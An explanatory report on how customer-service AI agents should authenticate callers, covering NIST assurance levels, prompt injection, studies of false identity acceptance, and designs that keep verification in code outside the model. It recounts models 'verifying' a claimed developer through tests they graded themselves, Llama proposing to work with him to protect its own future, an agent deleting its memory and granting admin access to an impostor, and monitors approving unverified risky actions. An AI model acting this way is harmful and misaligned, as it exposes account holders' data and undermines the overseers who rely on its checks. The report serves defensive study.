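# How conversational AI agents should authenticate the people they talk to

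## Authentication and the parts of a conversational agent

A conversational agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) that talks with people by text or voice and can act through connected software. Companies use these agents on their phone lines and in their chat windows. The agents may look up an order, reset a password, read out a record or send money. For most of these tasks, the company has to know who the person is. Authentication establishes that the person in the conversation is the account holder.

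Salesforce surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026 for its *State of Service*. It found that 66% of customer service organizations used AI agents, up from 39% in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?* Salesforce sells these agents, and the figure counts organizations rather than account requests. Intercom's *The AI deployment gap is widening, don’t get left behind*, from another vendor, draws on a survey of more than 2,400 professionals and describes many teams whose AI still does narrow work such as answering simple questions. So 66% is better read as an upper limit on the share of organizations that let an agent handle accounts. Account requests probably make up a good part of what reaches a company's own agent, though. Gartner (2026) notes that customers increasingly start with outside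 tools such as ChatGPT but still come to the company to transact or to get information about their own account.

### Identification, authentication and authorization

Suppose a woman calls her electricity company and tells the agent that she is Maria Jensen, that the company charged her twice in August, and that she wants the second payment back. Giving her name is identification. It picks out one account but doesn't prove that she is the account holder, since anyone who has seen one of Maria Jensen's bills could give the same name. Authentication is the next step, in which the company asks for something that only the account holder should be able to supply and checks what she gives. Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated person may see or do, including whether she gets the refund. Even if she is Maria Jensen, she may not get it, because there was only one charge or because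 a refund of that size needs a manager's approval.

An agent that pays out because the name a customer gives matches an account has not authenticated the customer. If the agent authenticates the customer properly but refunds a charge that never happened, the mistake is in authorization, and a stricter identity check would not have prevented it.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as showing that the claimant, the person whose identity is in question, has and can use at least one authenticator belonging to the account. An authenticator is something the service has already linked to the account, such as a password, phone or security key. Successful authentication gives reasonable assurance that today's caller is the same person who used the service before. It does not establish that this person is really Maria Jensen. A company checks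 that through identity proofing, if at all, when the account opens.

### Kinds of evidence and levels of assurance

A claimant can offer three kinds of evidence, or factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as the phone that receives a code; and something she is, such as a fingerprint or a voice. Different kinds tend to fail separately. A thief who buys a leaked customer file may get a person's birth date, address and account number, but not that person's phone. A second item of the same kind therefore adds much less security than it seems to. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* counts a PIN and a password together as a single factor, since the claimant knows both.

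The model from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the jobs in an identity check. The claimant uses an authenticator to produce some output, for instance by reading out a code. The verifier checks that the output matches what it expects from the account record, and passes a positive result to the relying party, the service that depends on the result. The relying party then opens a session. At the electricity company, one computer system may both check the evidence and act on the result, but these are still separate jobs, and a company can give either or both to a language model.

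The amount of evidence needed depends on what the check protects. NIST defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs). The table lists each level's requirements, from Temoshok and colleagues, and its typical uses, from NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*. Authentication is "phishing-resistant" if an impostor cannot collect its output and pass it on to the real service.

| Level | What the claimant must show | What users can typically reach | Time before a new check |
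|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor | No personal information; perhaps some stored preferences | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | Two different factors; the service must offer a phishing-resistant option | Their own personal information | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that cannot leave its device | Highly sensitive information | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

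For each group of users, an organization using the guideline rates the harm that could result if an intruder got in as one of them. It uses this rating of low, moderate or high to pick a starting level, which it then adjusts. Maria Jensen's bill is personal information, so under this scheme her call belongs at AAL2, and she would need two different kinds of evidence.

The guideline does not require her electricity company to ask for them. NIST (2025) released the final text, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025, replacing a 2017 version. It binds US federal agencies, which must use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online, but it does not cover national security systems. Private firms and state, local and tribal governments "may consider" it, so a bank or a shop that follows it does so by choice. The guideline is about online services, and it mentions call centers only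 as one of the other places where organizations manage identity and should consider it alongside their websites. Applying the levels to an agent on a phone line therefore takes some interpretation, even for an agency.

### The parts of an agent

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete agent in unusual detail. Their firm, Veris AI, built a test around "Rory", a voice agent on the billing line of a fictional utility, and ran it on fourteen combinations of commercial and open speech and language software. Rory is a useful example for following one request through an agent's parts, because a decision about identity can be made at nearly every stage.

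**Input.** In a chat window inside an app, the claimant has often signed in already. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the person authenticates to the app and the app sends her question and user details to the agent. A verifier has therefore authenticated her before the conversation starts. A phone call usually provides only sound, with no login. The two main ways to handle that sound are cascades, which chain a speech-to-text program, a language model and a text-to-speech program, and speech-to-speech systems, in which one model takes in audio and produces audio (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, *EVA-Bench*, 2026).

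In a cascade, the language model receives only a transcript of the caller's speech, so a separate component has to do any voice comparison. A speech-to-speech model receives the voice itself, so its behavior can depend on how the caller sounds, even if nobody designed it to. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Voice Agents* that combining the cascade's stages into one model also makes its intermediate decisions harder to inspect. Transcription errors can also affect identification. If the software transcribes "Jensen" as "Jansen", the agent may look up somebody else's account.

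**Instructions and model.** The company's developers write the system prompt, a standing text that tells the model what it may offer and what it must ask first. Rory's prompt requires three items before any account access. The first two are the account number and the full name, and the third is the last four digits of the payment card, the postal code or the amount of the last bill. Meyer and colleagues call the third item a "second factor", but it isn't one in NIST's sense, because all three items are things the caller knows. The developers also decide whether the model judges the answers itself or passes them to a separate program. Rory's developers chose a separate program.

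**Tool calls.** A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the details, such as which account to look up or how much to refund. Rory has sixteen tools. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional reading of someone's speech becomes stored information, a plan or a request that software can execute. In an ordinary service call, this mostly happens at the tool call.

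A tool call can involve two identity decisions: whether to make the call before anybody has checked the claimant, and whose account it concerns. If the model fills in the account number, it has in effect decided who is calling. Microsoft warned that a claimant's words could lead the model to enter another customer's ID, and recommended that ordinary code take the ID from the login record instead. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that several people use in one conversation, found that tool frameworks still accept whatever requester identity the agent declares, without verifying the speaker. Across the four agents that could use tools, between 22% and 72% of episodes contained at least one tool call that conflicted with what the actual speaker wanted or had authority to do. Shared conversations are harder than a conversation with one customer, so those rates should not carry over directly,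 but the same gap exists wherever the model declares the identity.

**Company database.** Rory's records are in two systems, one for bills and card payments and one for payment arrangements. The tools' code controls access to both. A verification tool compares the caller's three items with the records and returns only whether they match. No account tool works until they match, whatever the model writes. The verification tool locks after three failed attempts, but the caller can still speak to a human. After a caller passes, the account tools use the account that the verification tool confirmed and ignore any account number from the model.

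**Reply.** The agent's reply can still help an impostor. If it says that the postal code was wrong, the impostor learns which item to work on. Rory's verification tool reports only the number of attempts left, so the model has no information about which item was wrong, and the prompt forbids guessing. But Meyer and colleagues point out that the tool cannot stop the model from making this information up.

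### One stream of text

Before each reply, software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, any records the tools have returned and the claimant's latest words into a single sequence, which the model then continues. Training can make a model favor the developers' text, and developers can mark where one part ends and another begins, but those marks are also text in the sequence.

Prompt injection is the insertion of text that a model follows as an instruction, even though the text's author had no authority to instruct the model. It is possible because the software puts trusted and untrusted text into one prompt, and the model enforces no security boundary between them.

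In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for decades attackers have slipped commands into web forms that should have held only data. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully eliminated, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into acting on their behalf. David C therefore advises using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and treating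 better training and marking of data as ways to make an attack less likely.

His main example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. Authentication is a more awkward case because the untrusted author is the claimant herself, who adds to the prompt at every turn before the company has decided whether to trust her. Her words need not be an attack. "I already went through security with your colleague" may be true, but it enters the model's input as ordinary text, with no record attached to show that the check took place.

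### Admitting an impostor, locking out the account holder

A verifier can fail by letting an impostor in or by turning the account holder away. NIST treats these as separate dimensions of risk. The first is the harm an intruder could do, and the second is the harm the identity system does to legitimate users who cannot get through it or give up in frustration.

The harm an impostor can do depends on what the agent's tools can access. An impostor could use Rory's tools to read someone's bills and change how the utility sends them, and might use a bank's to move money. NIST has each organization rate the harm for itself, without setting a dollar figure, and include harm to people who never use the service but would suffer from a break-in.

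Each lockout costs less, and part of that cost is easy to estimate. Deloitte Digital's *The future of service is the story of now* (2026) puts the average cost of a contact handled by a human at $7.80, up from $6.70 in 2024. A customer whom the agent wrongly rejects will often turn to a human, so $7.80 is a rough floor for the cost of a lockout. It excludes the customer's time, the harm from delaying an urgent request, and the loss of customers who leave.

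For a given set of questions, reducing the number of impostors accepted tends to increase the number of genuine callers rejected, and vice versa. Rory's limit of three attempts makes guessing harder, but it also locks out a genuine caller whose account number the agent mishears three times. Its name check compares names by sound, so it accepts "Jansen" for "Jensen". This keeps some genuine callers from being rejected but makes it slightly easier for impostors to pass.

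A test that measures only one of the errors can therefore mislead. Meyer and colleagues found that agents followed the rule against account access before verification in 99.0% of calls. But a call in which the agent never verifies anyone also satisfies that rule, so the figure is no evidence that genuine callers got in.

Other tests suggest that many do not. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran simulated customer calls on voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026 and examined failed calls by hand. Authentication was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and everything after that point failed too. In *τ-Elicitation* (September 2026), agents captured about 75% of items correctly on calls that required three, and got all three right on 53% of those calls. If errors were independent,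 the second figure would be about 42% (0.75³), so the errors evidently cluster in some calls. Checking each item as it came in and asking again raised success on calls with several items from 64% to 82%.

The burden may fall more heavily on callers with some accents. When Ray and colleagues gave the simulated callers a range of accents and changed nothing else, the share of retail tasks completed fell by 18 percentage points for xAI's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 1 for Google's. The accents were synthetic, so the sizes of these drops are indicative at best, but a company that tests its agent only on standard American speech could miss this kind of lockout problem.

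## How language models respond to claims about identity

Language models routinely adjust their answers to what people say about themselves. If a woman says she teaches ten-year-olds and wants help explaining fractions, the model will aim its answer at ten-year-olds, and little harm is done if she made that up. Accepting claims this readily is a problem when the claim would give someone access to an account. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) reports that N. V. Kulkarni and J. V. Tawade described the general weakness in June 2026: a model may change its behavior because of a claim of identity or permission that it cannot check against anything outside the conversation.

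Whether a model accepts a claim about identity can depend on how the conversation goes. In Abbas and Xu's experiment, none of five models accepted a flat claim, but three accepted the same claim later in the conversation.

### A test that the model writes and grades

Abbas and Xu, of Purdue University, studied what happens after a model correctly rejects an identity claim. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through ordinary chat interfaces, and ran Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, on a Windows computer. The claimant said he had helped develop the model. All five models declined to accept this on his word alone.

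The researchers then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. If the model did, they answered the questions and asked for a verdict of "verified", "not verified" or "cannot verify". Their answers combined published information about the model family with detailed engineering explanations. They never supplied an employee record, a company login or any other evidence from outside the conversation.

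Claude refused to write a test, explaining that it could ask about internal details but had no authoritative record to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but treated the answers as a measure of technical knowledge, and its verdict on identity was "cannot verify".

The other three models accepted the claimant. Qwen rated his answers as going beyond ordinary public knowledge, returned "verified" and greeted him as a member of the original team. Mistral asked about several topics, including an undisclosed dataset and proprietary metrics. It had no independent source for the correct answers, but judged his consistent with what a developer would know and also returned "verified". Llama reached the same conclusion in looser language and later proposed working with him to protect its future.

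Abbas and Xu call this outcome conversational false authentication. It occurs when a model accepts or confirms a privileged identity, or behaves as if the claim were true, although no trusted authentication signal supports it. In their notation, Auth_ext(U, R) is 1 if something outside the model has established that user U holds role R, and 0 otherwise. Auth_M(U, R) is 1 if the model's output implies that U holds the role. False authentication is then the combination

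Auth_ext(U, R) = 0 and Auth_M(U, R) = 1.

In the strong form of acceptance, the model explicitly confirms the claimant's identity, for example with a verdict of "verified". In the weak form, the model never confirms the identity but relies on it anyway, for example by telling the claimant what he can already access "as my developer". The weak form is probably harder for a company to catch, because a search of its transcripts for "verified" would miss it.

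### Why passing proves knowledge and not identity

Unlike Rory's verification tool, Qwen and Mistral had no records to compare the answers with. They wrote the questions, set the criteria for a good answer and graded the answers themselves, so they could judge only whether the claimant sounded like an insider. Fluent made-up answers could score as well as true ones, and a real developer with a poor memory could fail.

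Even a grader with the right answers would mostly have measured knowledge. How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how much likelier a developer is to pass than an impostor:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | developer) / P(pass | impostor)

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of real developers would pass a test of their knowledge, and so would 90% of impostors who prepared with public documents and another language model. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a claimant who had one chance in 10,000 of being a developer still has roughly one chance in 10,000. Harder questions help only if they widen the gap between the two pass rates. Abbas and Xu doubt that obscure questions will do this, because leaked material, collaborators and other models can supply convincing answers.

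### What the accepted claim changed

The mistaken verdicts had little visible effect. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verified status changed what they would disclose, how they applied safety rules or which tools they could use. Both answered no, and neither gave the claimant new privileges.

Most of this evidence, however, is the models' own account of how they would behave, which can be wrong. In the same study, Llama accepted the claimant and then claimed to see its own runtime settings and infrastructure, but some of what it described conflicted with the Windows computer it was running on. Llama's later behavior is better evidence that access did not change, because it kept refusing specific requests for server names, internal addresses and keys.

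The experiment also involved no customer records and no refund tool, so there was little to give away. Abbas and Xu argue that the danger begins when a company's software copies the model's judgment into stored memory or a tool call, a step they did not observe. They conclude that text from a model should never create or change the record of who someone is.

The experiment is small, covering five models and one staged protocol. Abbas and Xu report a single outcome for each model rather than a rate over repeated conversations, so repeating the test might show Qwen refusing or Claude complying. They identify ChatGPT and Claude only by product name, so it is hard to tell which versions resisted.

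It is also unclear how well the results apply to people who claim to be customers rather than developers. A stranger's claim to have built the model is unlikely to be true, whereas most people who phone a utility are its customers, so a model has less reason to be suspicious of them. But companies usually instruct their agents to verify callers, and often provide a separate program to do it. These differences should have opposite effects on whether a model accepts a false claim, and the experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

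### When the word "unverified" goes missing

Many agent systems use several models in sequence. One proposes an action, others summarize the case and shorten the summary for storage, and a safety monitor, which may also be a language model, approves or refuses the action. The monitor often sees only the shortened text. If that text keeps the claim that the action is authorized but omits that nobody checked it, the monitor cannot recover that fact. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect of this omission.

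Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with verified authorization but not without it, such as paying a customer the $480 refund described in a support ticket. He added 16 harmless actions as a control. Eleven models served as monitors, and each saw every action with four versions of the accompanying note:

- **No claim:** the request alone.
- **Labeled unverified:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
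- **Label lost:** "this action is authorized".
- **Verified:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The table gives approval rates for the risky actions, in percent, for seven of the eleven monitors. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the rate is the share of sampled answers that approved the action. For the others, it is the average probability the model assigned to approving.

| Monitor | No claim | Labeled unverified | Label lost | Verified |
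|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first five monitors approved far more often once the label marking the claim as unverified was gone, and they then treated the bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B is perhaps more worrying. It approved 4% of the risky actions when the note made no claim and 99% when the note claimed authorization, even though the note labeled the claim unverified. Preserving the label would not help with a model like that.

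Removing the label also removed the words that attributed the claim to another agent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a single word. When Hu replaced "unverified" with "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% for "unverified" in the same check. Saying that the claim came from someone else evidently did not work as a warning. This matters for customer service, where someone might naturally write a note such as "caller says she already passed security".

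Ordinary software can lose the warning label even without an attacker. Hu had models summarize or shorten notes that carried the label, and two other models judged whether its meaning survived. The summarizers lost it entirely in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and the models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36% to 90% of theirs.

In a full chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, monitors approved between 57% and 81% of risky actions, depending on the monitor, compared with between 0% and 5% when the label was intact. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases rather than 59%, but the two monitors in that test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In many of the summaries, the main clause stated that the action was authorized, and a caveat came at the end.

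With the label in place, the three monitors in the full chain also rejected between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests. Once the chain had processed the notes, they rejected none. The label had therefore made them more likely to reject nearly any request, without making them much better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Hu also tried instructing the monitors to accept only verified authorization. This eliminated the effect of losing the label in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B and made Llama-3.1-8B reject many legitimate requests.

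These monitors are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The nine open models have at most 14 billion parameters, and newer models may read such notes more carefully. Hu also tested claims that an action is authorized, not claims about who a caller is. But an identity claim can lose its label in the same way, if "the caller says she is Maria Jensen" becomes "Maria Jensen called". Hu recommends storing the verification status as a separate field attached to the claim, so that no model has to preserve it in prose.

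### Impersonation and stricter identity rules

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, tested false identities more directly. In their simulations, one agent held sensitive information about a person and another agent tried to get it. They scored each simulation from 0%, if nothing leaked, to 100%, if the first agent gave everything away in its first action. Later or partial leaks scored in between, so the percentages are not shares of conversations.

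When the agent's prompt required explicit consent from the person concerned, the average score was 2.5%. It rose to 42.2% when the requesting agent impersonated that person and gave the consent itself. The requester sent these messages from its own account, and Zhang and Yang think such a crude impersonation would never work on a human. The agent that required consent did not reliably check who had given it.

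Stricter rules helped when Zhang and Yang rewrote the prompt to require the agent to verify the sender's identity at every step and contact the person concerned if necessary. The score under impersonation fell to 7.1%, and the score across 100 other scenarios fell from 32.4% to 4.9%.

Those figures are for GPT-4.1 mini. The stricter rules reduced the score from 6.8% to zero when the larger GPT-4.1 guarded the information. They made almost no difference with the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (17.1% against 16.1%), and the score rose slightly with Qwen3-32B, from 9.4% to 11.6%. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such detailed instructions closely enough. If so, a company that switches its agent to a cheaper model could lose much of the protection even if the prompt stays the same.

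In a small test outside the simulation, GPT-5.1 handled a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser. The impersonation succeeded in three of five trials, and in the other two the agent flagged the consent as suspicious. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%), but they show that the weakness is not confined to simulated email or to the older models.

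### A stranger accepted as the owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI personal assistants their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat platform. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and were free to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, whose instructions it was supposed to put first. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

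In one case, a researcher tried to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash by adopting the owner's display name. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no access to that history and inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to its owner. Without checking further, it followed instructions to delete its stored memory and settings and to hand over administrative access.

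The same model thus passed one identity check and failed a nearly identical one within a single study. The user ID would have exposed the impostor in both channels, but nothing required the agent to check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which they expect to help only partly. They add that this fix is specific to Discord and is much harder to apply where no stable identifier exists.

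People often did not need to impersonate an agent's owner, because the agents complied with most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. The agent Ash gave a list of 124 email records, and later the contents of nine messages, to a researcher who had no claim to them. Another agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but revealed the owner's private email address in the exchange. A third withheld a Social Security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it as part of a complete email. In these cases the agents seem to have based their decisions more on how harmful a request looked than on who made it, so judging identity better might not have helped.

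Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents were early prototypes with far broader access to their machines than a billing agent would normally have. Some attempts to manipulate them failed. The Discord case is still relevant to customer service, because a customer who calls back or moves from chat to phone may also start a conversation in which the agent has no record of the earlier one.

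### What OpenAI's published rules settle

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, addresses part of this problem by ranking the sources of instructions. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then the developer who built the application, then the user. The application, not the model, assigns each message a role, such as developer or user. If a customer types that she is the developer, her message still has only a user's authority. Under these rules, the claim that Abbas and Xu tested should have given the claimant no extra authority, whether or not the model treated it as true.

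Roles do not distinguish one user from another, however. Maria Jensen and an impostor holding her electricity bill would both write in the user role, which gives them equal authority. For a company's agent, this problem is more common than impostors posing as the developer, since few need to do that if they can pose as the customer.

OpenAI also tells the model to treat quoted text and tool output as information, and not to follow instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated it to them. This should stop the model from issuing a refund because of an instruction in a stored note. But a note that a caller has passed a security check is a factual claim, not an instruction, and the model still has to decide whether to believe it, which is the decision Hu's monitors got wrong.

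When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user to confirm it before taking any action that could cause harm. This is sensible when a customer has pasted in text from a web page, because she can say whether she wants the model to follow the instructions in it. It offers no protection against an impostor, who would simply confirm.

These rules come from the October 27, 2025 version, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Both changes could affect how models respond when users say who they are, but the summary of neither revision mentions identity claims.

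## Keeping the identity check outside the model

OpenAI's roles determine how much authority a customer has, but they don't establish which customer she is. Abbas and Xu, whose experiment got three models to accept a fake developer, argue that ordinary software has to do that. The model can ask for a code, explain why the company needs it and apologize if the code fails, but it should not decide whether the claimant has passed.

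They put the rule formally. Let TrustedIdentity_t be what the system holds about the claimant's identity after turn t of the conversation. If everything new in the next turn comes from the user or the model, then

TrustedIdentity_{t+1} = TrustedIdentity_t.

Only a validated result from an external authenticator may change the recorded authentication status, so it stays the same even if a claimant completely convinces the model of their identity.

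### What the record holds

This record, called the verified session state, is kept outside the model and shows who has authenticated, how, and until when. Abbas and Xu give it four fields, and the table shows their values for Maria Jensen after she signs in to her electricity company's app.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The identity or role | Customer 20418 |
| Issuer | The system that did the check | The company's login service |
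| Assurance | The strength of the evidence | Two factors: password and phone |
| Expiry | When the company needs a new check | 3:40 p.m. today |

Leaving out any of the last three fields weakens security. Without the issuer, a tool cannot distinguish a login result from a note written by another model. Without the assurance, a customer who has shown one weak factor gets the same access as a customer who has shown two strong ones. Without an expiry, a chat window that Maria leaves open on a library computer stays logged in as her all day.

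The model may read the record, for instance to greet her by name, but neither she nor the model can write to it. Each sensitive tool then allows or refuses the requested action based on the trusted identity and the company's policy, without using the model's opinion of the claimant. This follows the principle that a system should check every access every time. Abbas and Xu take it from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it complete mediation.

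### Logging in before the chat

In the simpler form of this design, the customer authenticates before the conversation starts. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, describes the arrangement for its chat widget roughly as follows:

1. An administrator generates a signing key and gives it to a developer, who builds it into a service on the company's own servers.
2. When a customer has logged in to the company's website or app, this service creates a token, a small piece of data containing her unique customer ID, and signs it with the key.
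3. The website or app passes the token to Zendesk, which verifies the claimed identity.

Anyone can write a token that names Maria Jensen, but the signature shows that it came from someone who holds the company's key. A thief can still use a stolen token while it is valid, so Zendesk recommends a reasonably short expiry time. The token may also contain an email address and a field that records whether the customer has proved she owns the address. If that field is false, Zendesk identifies her only by the customer ID.

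The company's software then has to pass this identity to the agent's tools. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, it can attach "session attributes" to the conversation. AWS's *Control agent session context* explains that these last for the whole session and reach the code that carries out tool calls. AWS's *Prompt and Session Attributes* gives the example of a human resources agent whose users enter through their employer's single sign-on, one login that covers many systems. The login supplies each user's name and employee ID, which the application can store as session attributes.

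*Passing information through context*, a guide for Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, advises developers to give the model the minimum information it needs for its task. It distinguishes information relevant to the model, such as the user's name or the current time, from information that only the surrounding code needs, such as a login token. Keeping the token out of the model's input prevents the model from repeating it in a reply.

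Even after a secure login, an application can give the agent the wrong identity. In the example from TanStack's *Runtime Context*, the server takes the user ID from its own login check. Other values come from the customer's browser, and TanStack tells developers to treat these as under the customer's control and to validate each one before use. If a developer took the customer ID from the browser's message without checking it, the claimant could choose any identity, and the agent's tools would treat it as verified.

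### Checking during the conversation

With most phone callers and many visitors to a public website, there is no login to hand over, so the agent has to start the check itself. Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, describes how this works in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for service agents:

1. A visitor asks for something that involves customer data, and the agent's instructions trigger a request for verification.
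2. The agent asks for her username or email address, and a ready-made action emails her a code.
3. She gives the code to the agent, which passes it to a second action called Verify Customer. This is an ordinary workflow that checks the code and looks for a matching customer.
4. The result goes into two variables. "Verified" confirms that she passed, and "Verified Customer Id" points to her record.

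As with Rory's verification tool, the model only passes on what the customer says and gets back a pass or a fail.

Ozil calls this only the first half of the job. The second half is making the tools depend on the two variables, which he shows with an agent for a fictional resort. Any visitor can ask it about activities or the weather, but a filter on "Verified" blocks the actions that manage bookings. When a verified guest books something, the software fills in the guest's ID from "Verified Customer Id". With the filter alone, a verified guest could still book in someone else's name.

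Developers can run the check and forget to store its result. Martin's *Missing output assignment for Agentforce customer verification* documents an automatic code review rule that looks for this mistake. A tester could easily miss it in a trial conversation, because the agent would still ask for a code and accept the right one. The tester would see the error only by skipping the code and asking for the data anyway.

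The identity check also depends on what else can write to the variables. In a Salesforce training exercise, the agent's script links one customer ID directly to the messaging session and declares "VerifiedCustomerId" as "mutable", meaning that its value can change. This is necessary if the check happens midway through the chat, but Abbas and Xu's rule holds only if the developer makes sure that nothing except the verification action changes the value.

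Some platforms avoid passing a code through the chat. When a conversation in Microsoft's Copilot Studio reaches a point that requires a login, the page hosting the chat can request a token from the company's Microsoft identity service. Copilot Studio exchanges that token for an access token and sets the variable "IsLoggedIn". A user who has already signed in to the page may not see a login prompt. Zendesk lets customers sign in to its help center partway through a chat and merges the earlier, unauthenticated session with their profile. This saves them from starting again, but it also adds messages to their history that were written before anyone had checked who was writing.

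These platforms make it easy to store the value, one of the four fields that Abbas and Xu want. The two Salesforce variables that Ozil describes record who passed the check, but not how strong it was or when it expires. Zendesk's tokens have an expiry time, and Amazon's attributes disappear when the session ends. A company that wants to require more than an emailed code for refunds will probably have to add the assurance field itself.

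### One request in two designs

Suppose Maria Jensen has signed in and asks for her mother's latest bill. She reads out her mother's account number from a letter. She may have a good reason, but the company has no record that she is allowed to see that account.

In an unsound design, the billing tool takes an account number as its argument, and the only protection is an instruction in the system prompt to open just the authenticated customer's account. The model may follow that instruction most of the time, but here it calls the tool with the mother's number. The tool connects to the database with the agent's own access, which covers every customer, and returns the bill. Maria logged in successfully, but nothing connected her login to the lookup, so any other customer with that letter could have got the same bill.

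In a sound design, the model supplies only the month to the billing tool. The tool's code takes the customer number from the verified session state, much as Rory's account tools take it from the verification tool. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, supports this directly. The developer passes in the user ID as fixed data at the start of a run, and LangChain hides the tool's user ID parameter from the model.

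If Maria asks for her mother's bill, the tool will return Maria's own, and the model may read it out as her mother's. To prevent this, the tool should return the account holder's name with the bill, or the developer can keep the account number as an argument and have code compare it with the one in the session. In an example from Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, code compares the user ID in the model's call with the one in the session before the tool runs. If they differ, the code blocks the call and returns an error, which would let the model tell Maria that it can't open that account. The comparison has to cover every tool that takes a customer's ID. Google recommends putting general rules like this in a plugin that applies to all of a company's agents.

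Google also describes a safeguard that works even if the agent's code lets the call through. The tool can act with the user's identity instead of the agent's, so that the billing system itself checks whether Maria may see the record. Google considers the agent's identity sufficient on its own only where all users have the same level of access, which a utility's customers do not. Using the user's identity doesn't fully solve the problem, because users often delegate broader permissions than the agent needs.

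Maria still doesn't have the bill. A sympathetic human might have read it to her, but the sound design doesn't let the AI agent do so. The company has to authorize her by recording that she may act for her mother, and the tool has to check that record as well as her identity.

### A false identity from the software

The sound design depends on the software recording the right person. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that ServiceNow's software could record the wrong person.

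ServiceNow's platform handles IT support and other internal work for large organizations. Employees can talk to its chatbot from outside programs such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, so the platform has to check that each message comes from an approved program and determine which employee wrote it. According to AppOmni, both checks were weak in a set of integrations that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The program authenticated itself with a secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer. The platform then linked the sender to an employee's account by email address, without requiring further proof. An outsider could therefore impersonate any user and bypass the organization's usual login protections.

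NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, lists a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow assigned that score, and NIST has not published its own. Costello reported the flaw on October 23, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later on most of the systems it hosts. It also provided updates to customers who run the software themselves. The public entry followed on January 12, 2026. Costello told TechInformed that all customers had been at risk, because ServiceNow supplied the AI agent in his demonstration to all of them by default.

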